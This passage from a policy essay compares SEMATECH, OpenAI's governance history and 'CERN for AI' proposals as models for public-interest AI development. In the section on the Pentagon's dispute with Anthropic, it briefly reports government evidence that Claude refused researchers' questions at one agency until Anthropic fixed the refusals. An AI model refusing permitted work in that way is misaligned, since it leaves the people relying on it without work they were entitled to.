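The auditors asked all fourteen founding members whether SEMATECH had been worth the money, and every company but Micron answered. Six said they were at least breaking even. Two more, AT&T and Texas Instruments, said they had first reached that point in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic said they had gained less than they expected, and the other three gave no overall verdict. NCR said that new technology had reached its production lines 9 to 12 months sooner.

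These answers deserve some caution, because the companies gave them while Congress was considering whether to keep funding half of SEMATECH's budget. But the members were spending their own money too, and two of the three that left out of dissatisfaction had told the auditors they were disappointed.

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American chip companies, including six SEMATECH members, to measure research spending as a share of sales from 1970 to 1993. The members' average rose from 10.5% before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. The average for the other companies rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

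Some of that difference could come from new companies that spent heavily on research from the beginning, so Irwin and Klenow controlled for each company's usual spending, its age, its spending in the previous year and industry-wide conditions each year. Membership was still associated with a drop of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. They applied a rough middle value of 1.4 points to the six members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, which gives about $300 million less research spending a year. That figure already counts the members' dues as research.

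They see this as a sign of less duplication, which they call the "sharing" hypothesis. If fourteen companies each test the same new machine, they pay for much the same work fourteen times. A joint test lets them learn as much for less money. Under the rival "commitment" hypothesis, SEMATECH got companies to pay for research that helps everyone and that each would otherwise leave to the others. Spending should then have risen, by as much as 1% of sales.

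If sharing explains the estimated cut, the case for the subsidy is weak, since companies have good reason to save money together without help from taxpayers. The members may instead have done less research, which would be worse, and the federal grant would have covered only a third of the cut.

Spending figures cannot show whether members cut duplicated research or useful research. Faster productivity growth among members would have shown that they were getting more from their research, but the productivity data were too erratic to show anything. Members' profits rose compared with those of other companies, which fits either explanation, because cutting useful research also raises profits for a while. Irwin and Klenow also asked the members and got five replies. Two companies said that SEMATECH had made research more efficient and let them spend less, and three reported no change. These replies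 are weak evidence that members cut duplicated research.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join, and the method compares members with outsiders, who may have changed their spending because of SEMATECH. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later US National Academies assessment, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. "Small" is debatable, since 1.4 points is more than a tenth of what the members would otherwise have spent.

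### Cooperation for the members' own goals

SEMATECH helped its members reach the technological frontier but did not have to reach it alone. Its budget was about a tenth of what just six of them spent on research. An AI consortium of that relative size could develop safety tests or common standards but could not train a frontier model.

The companies had the right to make decisions, and the Pentagon could accept this because it wanted much the same thing. DARPA told the auditors that it invested mainly to strengthen American chip manufacturing. Nobody on the board represented people who wanted the industry to do something else. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of the research money went to projects expected to produce usable results within one to three years.

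The terms of use favoured members first, then anyone who could buy the equipment. The public benefited indirectly. SEMATECH counted $34.7 billion in taxes from its members as the government's return on investment, but companies such as IBM and Intel would have paid a great deal of tax without the consortium.

SEMATECH outlasted its subsidy and the loss of three members, but its public purpose was less durable. Its mission in 1987 was to give the American industry "the domestic capability for world leadership in manufacturing". By 1996 its aim was "shared competitive advantage" for members.

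Public money changed SEMATECH's agenda in one good example. From 1993 to 1995, a congressional committee recommended that SEMATECH spend set amounts on cleaner production methods. The recommendation wasn't binding, but SEMATECH spent more than the recommended amount every year, sometimes more than double. A funder can evidently add a public goal to a consortium's work, though this one was fairly easy to accept because recycling acid also saves on raw materials. SEMATECH's final report describes no case in which members gave up a profitable product for the public's sake, as steering superintelligence could require.

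Rivals can therefore cooperate without changing what they work for. SEMATECH's board expected shared manufacturing research to free money that members could spend on designing their own products. If AI companies shared the cost of safety research, they could likewise spend the savings on racing each other to superintelligence. To prevent that, a consortium would need some say over what its members do in their own laboratories. SEMATECH never had this, and antitrust law protects companies least when they make such agreements.

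## OpenAI: how a charter for public benefit fared against investors and military customers

OpenAI has always been a private organisation, not a public-private consortium, and no government or university has a vote on its board. It is relevant here because its leaders have tried a series of legal devices to hold an AI laboratory to a public mission: a non-profit, a charter, a cap on profits, a board that could fire the chief executive, and a charitable foundation that controls a company. A consortium would need some of the same devices, and OpenAI's history is the fullest record of what happens to them once large sums of money are involved.

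### The non-profit and its need for compute

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. Its stated aim was to develop AI for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). A non-profit has no shareholders, so nobody could buy control of OpenAI or demand a dividend, but OpenAI also could not offer investors a return on their money.

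By March 2019, OpenAI's leaders had noticed that the most impressive AI systems also used the most computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money while serving its mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

The purely non-profit laboratory had kept investors out for a little over three years, but its leaders saw no way to pay for frontier research without them. Musk, who later sued over the change, seems to have accepted this at the time. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that he agreed in 2018 that the laboratory probably needed a for-profit arm, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

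### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It commits the company to a primary duty to humanity and to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also says that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, so under its own rules the company could never have stayed small and only done safety research.

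The charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

Suppose a rival looked 60% likely to build AGI in that time. OpenAI would have to accept the estimate, decide that the rival shared its values and took safety seriously, and negotiate the terms of its help. The charter gives no outsider a say in these decisions, and OpenAI could find a reason to keep competing at any step. If OpenAI believes it is ahead, it never has to consider whether to help a rival.

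OpenAI has not announced that any rival met the condition. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out five new principles and leaves out the promise. In it, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the new principles to mean that the company would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. But the 2018 charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company has not formally withdrawn it.

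Altman argues that nobody can plan for AGI without changing position as they learn, and he promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change. It may also be more realistic to expect several laboratories to solve a problem together than to expect one to surrender to another. But the old promise at least had a condition that outsiders could check, while an expectation of working together at some point is too vague for anyone to say that OpenAI has broken it.

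### The profit cap

The 2019 structure put a new company, OpenAI LP, under the non-profit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and everything above it belonged to the non-profit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the limit after $1 billion in returns.

OpenAI added rules to protect the mission. Investors and employees had to sign agreements putting the charter first, even if doing so cost them their stake. Only a minority of the directors could own part of the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

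OpenAI later explained that the cap also removed an incentive to pursue profit without limit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". This argument is good but limited, because until the company has earned an enormous amount, an investor with a 100-fold cap has almost the same reason to hurry as one without a cap. OpenAI negotiated later, lower caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

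### The board fires the chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave the public almost no detail. Microsoft, by then the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Five days after the firing, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

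The board's legal power worked as designed. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and no investor could veto the decision. But the laboratory depended on employees who could leave and computers that belonged to Microsoft. Without them, the directors would have controlled little more than a name and a charter. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

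A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the firing, so the episode was not simply a victory of profit over safety. The firm found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Other directors who explained the decision better might have kept the staff on their side. In the following months, the senior researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and The Decoder reports that they warned of too much focus on growth at the expense of safety.

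A consortium could be even more vulnerable to a walkout. Many of SEMATECH's engineers were on loan from its members, so they had employers to go back to.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the business from the non-profit. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, the non-profit would have become a philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety, and the business would have become a typical public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so the public has to rely on others to enforce it.

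In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change its restructuring plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to keep the non-profit in control. Both accepted the final deal that October.

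The non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's main powers, as the Delaware announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set them out, are these:

- It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
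- It must approve any change to the company's mission and any sale of the company's material assets.
- Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI removed the profit cap, and every owner now holds ordinary stock with no limit on returns. How much this cost the non-profit depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to $500 billion in total, with the non-profit receiving the rest.

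| Total paid out by the company | Non-profit's share under the caps | Non-profit's share with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $600 billion | $100 billion | $156 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |

On these invented numbers, the foundation does better under the new deal as long as the total stays below about $676 billion. It does far worse if OpenAI succeeds on the scale the cap was designed for. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. But its percentage shrinks when OpenAI issues new shares. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If the foundation bought none of those shares, its 26% stake fell to about 22%.

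### For and against the new structure

The company's defence begins with the cost of research. By the figures SmartAsset cites, OpenAI expected about $36 billion in revenue in 2026, but also expected to spend nearly $280 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030. Few investors would cover such a gap in return for capped profits that a charity's board could withhold. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), adds that the foundation grows richer as the company does, and promises that the foundation will spend $25 billion, starting with health research and protection against AI risks. On this view, a poorer non-profit controlling a laboratory that had fallen behind would have done less for the public.

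At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion on paper, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A New York Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), calls the foundation the largest charity in the United States. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of the value of its stake. Since the deal closed only in late October, its grants in later years will be a fairer measure.

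Critics question whether the non-profit really controls the business. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 firing is arguably an exception, though its quick reversal supports his point. Experts who spoke to CalMatters (2025) also saw many ways for the for-profit company to end up in charge, and worried that OpenAI was misusing tax exemptions for charities.

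The overlap between the two boards gives critics a strong case. When the deal closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and a second director had to leave the company's board within a year. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". But when the company's board needs the foundation's approval, most of the directors deciding on the request will also sit on the board that made it.

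Directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, but they can weigh shareholders' interests in the usual way when deciding on prices, customers or who gets access. The directors themselves will often decide whether a particular question is about safety.

The foundation's powers also depend on a special class of shares, which its board may give up. California must receive at least 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or of the mission. This notice does not let Bonta's office veto the change, but it does give the office time to prepare a lawsuit. In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In November, its president, Greg Brockman, was preparing for a listing in 2027. A listing will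 bring in shareholders who never agreed to the 2019 promise that the charter comes first. Members of the public who buy shares will have no vote on directors while the foundation keeps its special class.

The widely reported removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement matters less than it seems. Gioino (2026) notes the removal in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traces it to the 2024 version. Delaware still describes the legal mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, and the agreement with California preserves the mission in the certificate of incorporation.

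### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor of xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023.

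On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed those claims. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found a claim late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission.

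Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, an analysis in Chinese that follows the case into August 2026, reports that Musk had asked for permission to appeal immediately and was still waiting for a decision. The judge had appointed a mediator. The claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law were still unresolved, and she had doubts about them because AI companies compete so fiercely.

The restructuring therefore survives, but without a ruling that it was lawful. Musk lost because he sued too late, a problem that generally weakens private lawsuits as a way to protect charities. A charity's mission usually changes in small steps, so a donor who waits until the change is obvious may be too late to sue.

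### Military customers

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. It kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work, such as securing open-source software with DARPA, fitted its mission. The charter had never ruled out military customers, so nobody outside the company had a right to object, and the change required no vote by investors or approval from an attorney general.

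In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in what the department called "warfighting and enterprise domains". That is less than 1% of the revenue OpenAI expected for 2026, so the money alone hardly explains the change. Access to government probably mattered more, because OpenAI needs permits, power and friendly regulation for its data centres.

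At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified networks. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" and limited autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. The government could therefore loosen those limits by changing its own rules.

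OpenAI can argue that an elected government, acting within the law, has a better claim to decide on defence than a company. Critics answer that a laboratory with a duty to all of humanity should not help one country's armed forces. The Decoder interprets the April principles partly as a response to criticism of the agreement. According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, a boycott campaign called QuitGPT also attacked the company's closeness to US politics.

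### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed its own $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. The negotiations failed, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts.

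On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the department bar contractors from using the company's products in Pentagon work. He relied on two laws, which the courts treated differently. One covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that on 27 August a federal court in California found that Hegseth had misused this law and had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. The court permanently blocked the designation made under this law.

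The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two to one. The majority ruled that a supplier can be a risk without any hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It also found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

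According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable that the department feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was installed. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and might influence it through updates.

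In mid-November, Anthropic was still challenging the appeals court's decision. The designation stays in force unless a court or the department changes it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could let the government take a tool meant for hostile suppliers and use it against American companies whose restrictions get in its way.

The Pentagon has a serious argument. Soldiers need equipment that works when they use it, and voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. But the department could have bought from another company. Instead, it told other contractors what they may use in its projects, which made Anthropic's refusal much more expensive. The department did not seize the company or stop it from selling to civilians, so the designation is a mild example of what a host state can do. A consortium whose charter banned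 certain military uses would face the same pressure from any host state that wanted them, and probably more if the consortium had the only system of its kind.

### Promises with and without an enforcer

OpenAI passes the capability test more clearly than any organization that stayed non-profit. It got there by loosening its limits on investors each time it needed more money, so its success does not show that a laboratory can keep strict limits and still reach the frontier. Its leaders could reply that the investors would otherwise have funded a competitor with no public mission.

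Decision-making power belongs to a small board that chooses the company's directors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware monitor it. Humanity as a whole has no vote. Some voters in those two states have an indirect say because they elect their attorneys general, but citizens of other countries, such as Kenya or France, have none.

OpenAI sets its own terms of use, except where it has sold or conceded rights to large partners. Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032, according to Fortune (2025). The foundation can use OpenAI's models and research for its charitable work, but the public gets whatever the company decides to offer, free or for a fee.

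Whether OpenAI kept a promise depended mostly on whether anyone outside the company could enforce it. OpenAI ended its profit cap and its ban on military use, and its newer principles omit the promise to help a rival. Non-profit control survived a determined attempt to end it because two officials could go to court and OpenAI needed them not to object. But those officials still allowed the cap to end, and they can protect a promise from a company but not from the federal government. A consortium's founders would do well to give outsiders the right to sue over the promises the founders care about most, before the laboratory is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

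## CERN and the proposals for a CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model among people who want governments to develop AI together. Only states can be members, and companies take part as suppliers, so it is not a public-private consortium in the way SEMATECH was. Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" would give companies a much larger role.

### How CERN works

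The French physicist Louis de Broglie suggested a multinational laboratory in December 1949, as Seifert recounts. European scientists were leaving for the United States, and no single European country could match the American or Soviet programmes. Twelve states founded the laboratory under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force in September 1954.

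The convention limits CERN to fundamental research and work closely related to it. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Both rules were in the original text (FCDO, 1960) and remained after a revision in 1971. Changing either would require the written consent of every member state.

Each member state has one vote on CERN's governing Council, however much it pays. The Council decides most questions by simple majority, but two-thirds of all members must approve a new research programme, and admitting a new state requires a unanimous vote. With the 23 members CERN had in 2019, eight states could block a new programme.

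Members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years, though the Council can cap any one state's contribution. Without a cap, a country with 20% of the members' combined income would pay about 20% of the budget and have about 4% of the votes. A state that falls more than two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government.

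CERN's budget was more than a billion Swiss francs in 2012, according to *Enhancing Invenio Digital Library With An External Relevance Ranking Engine* (2012). Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, cost over 4 billion francs to build. CERN provides the accelerators, and visiting scientists do much of the research. *Personalized Search* (2015) reports just under 2,400 full-time employees and some 10,000 visitors from 608 universities and research centres.

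Companies benefit from CERN through contracts. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019) reports that CERN worked with over 4,200 firms between 1995 and 2015, and that member states expect their industries to win contracts in proportion to what they pay. This helps a finance minister defend the cost at home. A CERN for AI would have less contract money to spread among its members' industries, because much of its budget would go to the few companies that make the best AI chips.

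In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens explain why many European AI researchers want to copy this arrangement. Both are on the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of AI laboratories. They credit CERN's success to its treaty, its long-term public funding and its independence from industry and single governments. They also credit the practice of each country sending both a scientist and a political delegate to the Council, and the way researchers gather at one site and later take home what they learned. By that standard, they say, none of the European Union's current AI programmes is a CERN.

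### What people mean by a CERN for AI

*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, found no consistent view of what form a CERN for AI should take or what it should be for. It sorted other writers' proposals into five concepts. Three broader groups are enough to show where the proposals conflict: a CERN for AI could build frontier models, serve public needs such as health and climate research, or study safety.

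*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses "CERN for AI" to mean any international scientific megaproject focused on AI. It points out that CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion project ITER each cost more than a single university could afford and involved cooperation between geopolitical rivals. These precedents are encouraging, but they don't settle how the shared machines should be used.

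The same paper discusses differential technological development, a principle that favours the health and safety versions. Governments cannot easily stop dangerous technologies, but they can try to make protective ones arrive sooner. For example, they might give scarce computing power to defences against cyber attacks or engineered diseases before anyone can use cheap AI to cause them. The paper also warns that public money has funded unjustifiably risky research at non-profits in other fields, so subsidised computing would still need oversight.

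*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, describes one body for public needs and another for safety. The first, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be an international public-private partnership that brings advanced AI to people whom companies serve badly. A commercial model may not work well in their language, may cost too much, or may come with restrictions that stop local developers from adapting it.

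The Collaborative could pay companies for access to their models or for suitable products instead of training its own models, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts for poor countries. This would make it far cheaper than a frontier laboratory, but Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would achieve much where people lack infrastructure or training. They also worry about spreading dangerous abilities. For example, a model that can find and fix security holes in a hospital's software can probably also help somebody break in.

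Their AI Safety Project is closer to the original CERN. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to work on reducing risks. Chatham House notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and OpenAI have joined calls for a coordinated international effort on safety. But companies would have to let outsiders study their models closely, and the project might hire away the people who make those models safer. A researcher who can stop a bad release from inside a company may do more good there than at the project.

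### RAND's test of value

RAND proposes to use Porter's five forces, a tool from business strategy, to compare its five concepts. Companies use the tool to judge how attractive a market is by looking at existing competitors, possible new ones, substitutes for the product, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers. RAND applies it to public bodies to ask how much value each could add and what coordination problems each would have to overcome.

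The tool is useful because a public laboratory also needs a reason to exist alongside the organizations already doing the work. For example, a laboratory that trains frontier models would do badly on nearly every force (these judgments are not RAND's). It would compete with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and wait for the same chips they do. Its users could buy a commercial model instead. New competitors would also keep appearing, because the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues.

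A safety institute looks better, because rival laboratories can use its findings to make everyone safer at no loss to the institute. But it depends on companies for the models it needs to study, and they can refuse access or offer only an older version. Governments might help such an institute most by passing a law that requires companies to grant access.

The five forces describe markets, so they leave out legitimacy. A public laboratory might be worth having because voters can influence it, even if it offers little that companies couldn't sell. The framework also takes the market as given, while some of the most ambitious proposals aim to replace it.

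### Brundage's plan for a leading civilian project

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sets out a proposal of that kind. He imagines a small coalition of companies and countries that grows until its civilian project leads the world. He presents this as one scenario worth studying and is not certain it is the right plan.

His moral argument is that superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, so everyone should share the benefits, and its developer should answer to all of humanity. He also gives practical reasons. The best security engineer in the world currently helps only one laboratory, which may not be the one with the most capable model. A project with a large lead could also spend more time on safety, which is hard when several companies are nearly level.

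The coalition's members would start with security, because there is little point in pooling discoveries that a spy can copy. Brundage describes today's AI data centres as either big and insecure or small and secure. The coalition would press chipmakers for better protection, work on location trackers and tamper-proof identifiers, and build data centres that are both big and secure. Companies could share a site's power supply and guards while keeping separate chips. An agency such as America's NSA might regularly attack the defences to find weaknesses. Brundage is aiming for the top level of a five-level RAND scale for protecting model weights. Removing the weights would then require a highly visible series of decisions by many people.

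In the second step, which focuses on safety, companies would test one another's models for faults, and outside scientists would examine the most advanced ones on site or through special connections. The companies would also merge their safety policies into one plan for building more capable systems. Governments and the public would debate how much risk to accept. Brundage asks, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for the next level of capability. The project could sell or publish useful results at this stage to keep its members interested.

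In the third step, capability, the members would for the first time combine large amounts of computing power, engineers and secret methods to build systems well beyond human intelligence, with tests at agreed milestones. Brundage thinks this is the most dangerous step if the members are careless. He expects the resulting system to outperform any human organisation on any well-specified task that can be done on a computer.

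The fourth step is distribution. The project would apply its best system directly to hard problems and offer limited remote access to it. Weaker versions would be easier to use, and some might run in secure data centres around the world or be free to download. Brundage leaves open which technology would be free and which the companies could sell. That is a big omission, because the companies' investors would probably ask about it first.

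He suggests that companies start with small commitments. One gives 1% of its computing power, another matches it, the first raises its share to 3%, and so on. They could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed. Both are sensible answers to the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe, because no company has to make a large commitment alone.

Small steps don't remove the hard decision, though. If five companies with equal computing power each give 3%, the project has 15% of what one company started with, and every company's own laboratory is still much bigger. The project becomes larger than each company's laboratory only when each gives more than a sixth, and ten times as large when each gives two-thirds. Long before that, each company would have to accept that its own laboratory will no longer lead, and a company that stops at 10% while the others continue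 would be in a strong position.

Timing is also a problem, because Brundage's plan does not stop companies from improving their models during the first two steps. Putting security and safety first works only if that work is finished before somebody builds a system dangerous enough to need it.

Brundage wants to concentrate the machines in one project but share control over them. High-stakes decisions would need approval from a wide range of people, some of them perhaps chosen at random. He wants to include people with no stake in the race because a country with a secret project of its own could vote to slow the joint one and use the delay to catch up.

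Brundage would like the United States to lead the coalition from the beginning, with early roles for its close allies and for countries that matter to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the coalition would soon have to address the question of China. He is least sure about military use. He defines the project as civilian but considers allowing some defensive work.

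Brundage accepts that the project might fail like the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put atomic energy under international control. But private companies, not armies, created today's AI, and its supply chain has chokepoints that governments could use. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine essential for the most advanced chips. Brundage is right that this gives governments leverage, though a few of them could also use it to dominate the project.

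### Koukoulopoulos's public AI for researchers

Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician in Montreal, has a more modest aim in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026). His essay appeared in September on the blog of the mathematician Terence Tao, just after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians were arguing about how the company had obtained and released the solution.

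He wants governments to pay for frontier AI systems for academic research. Every researcher would have free basic access, and those who needed many AI agents or a great deal of computing power would apply for it. He has four complaints about leaving such systems to a few companies:

- Some research uses sensitive or classified data, so scientists need strong confidentiality and somebody to hold responsible for a leak.
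- Researchers reveal unpublished ideas when they use a company's AI. Even the possibility that a later system might reproduce those ideas damages trust.
- Companies gain from fast, spectacular results, while science also needs checking, proper credit and human understanding.
- The strongest systems are not available to everyone. The model behind the Navier–Stokes result was an internal one that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than its public models.

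The complaints about confidentiality are convincing, but addressing them doesn't require a public frontier model. A university consortium could run another organization's model on its own computers, or sign a contract that forbids the supplier to keep or reuse its data. Only the complaint about unequal access calls for a frontier system, because an older public model would leave the same gap between company scientists and everyone else.

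His worry about speed is harder to fix. He gives the example of Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years making the first improvement in more than a decade to a record about gaps between prime numbers. AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days. Free public AI would have given better tools to her, but also to thousands of other mathematicians, any of whom might have overtaken her. Equal access makes the contest fairer without slowing it down. Journals and universities could do more for young researchers by changing how they give credit.

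Koukoulopoulos thinks Canada and the European Union could start together. Canada has promised C$2 billion over five years for computing, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, and the EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for large AI data centres. Baldi, who also wants a large shared project for academic AI, says that university clusters costing $10 million to $100 million are at least 100 times too small. That implies at least $1 billion to $10 billion. The EU money reaches the top of that range but would be spread over up to seven sites.

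The International Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, criticised earlier proposals for focusing too narrowly on science and academia. Koukoulopoulos could fairly answer that a narrow purpose makes success more likely. He admits that public AI cannot stop companies from pursuing scientific results. His project would give scientists an alternative and perhaps push companies to offer somewhat better prices and terms, but the companies would still decide what to build next.

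### Is a CERN for AI a distraction?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI would rather not build a new laboratory. They think the main shortage is of political will to restrain the companies, not of research. They expect any CERN for AI that governments might fund to trail the leading companies and do little for safety, and they see almost no chance of a version that would help, such as a merger of all the leading companies during a pause. They would rather ministers spent their limited attention first on binding limits for dangerous systems and then on an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites.

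This is a good argument against a catch-up laboratory, especially if politicians present the laboratory as a safety measure. A new competitor could make the race worse. The argument is weaker against a safety institute, because limits on dangerous AI require reliable tests for identifying dangerous systems, and inspectors need tools that don't yet work well. The location trackers and tamper-proof chips in Brundage's first step would help inspectors even if the members never trained a model together.

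The best reply is that an inspection agency and a joint research lab can support each other. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes both. Only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import large numbers of advanced chips, and an international agency would check that they kept to it. A CERN for AI would train frontier models in one facility and share them with members under the agency's supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also pairs an inspection agency with joint development, through a partnership led by the United States.

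Joint development gives states a reason to accept inspections. A country that agreed only to limits would give up the chance to build the most powerful AI in return for safety that depended on the others keeping their word. If it also got access to the shared models, it would have something to lose by cheating. Ho and colleagues suggest the same incentive for their Collaborative.

The reply still doesn't show that governments should start with the laboratory. In the Future of Life Institute's plan, control over chips makes countries comply, and the shared models make compliance more attractive. Without that control, a country could take the models and keep racing. So the objectors seem right that chip controls should come before a frontier laboratory, though safety research could begin at once. Putting all frontier training in one place also raises separate problems, because it comes close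 to a legal monopoly.

### What particle physics did not have to deal with

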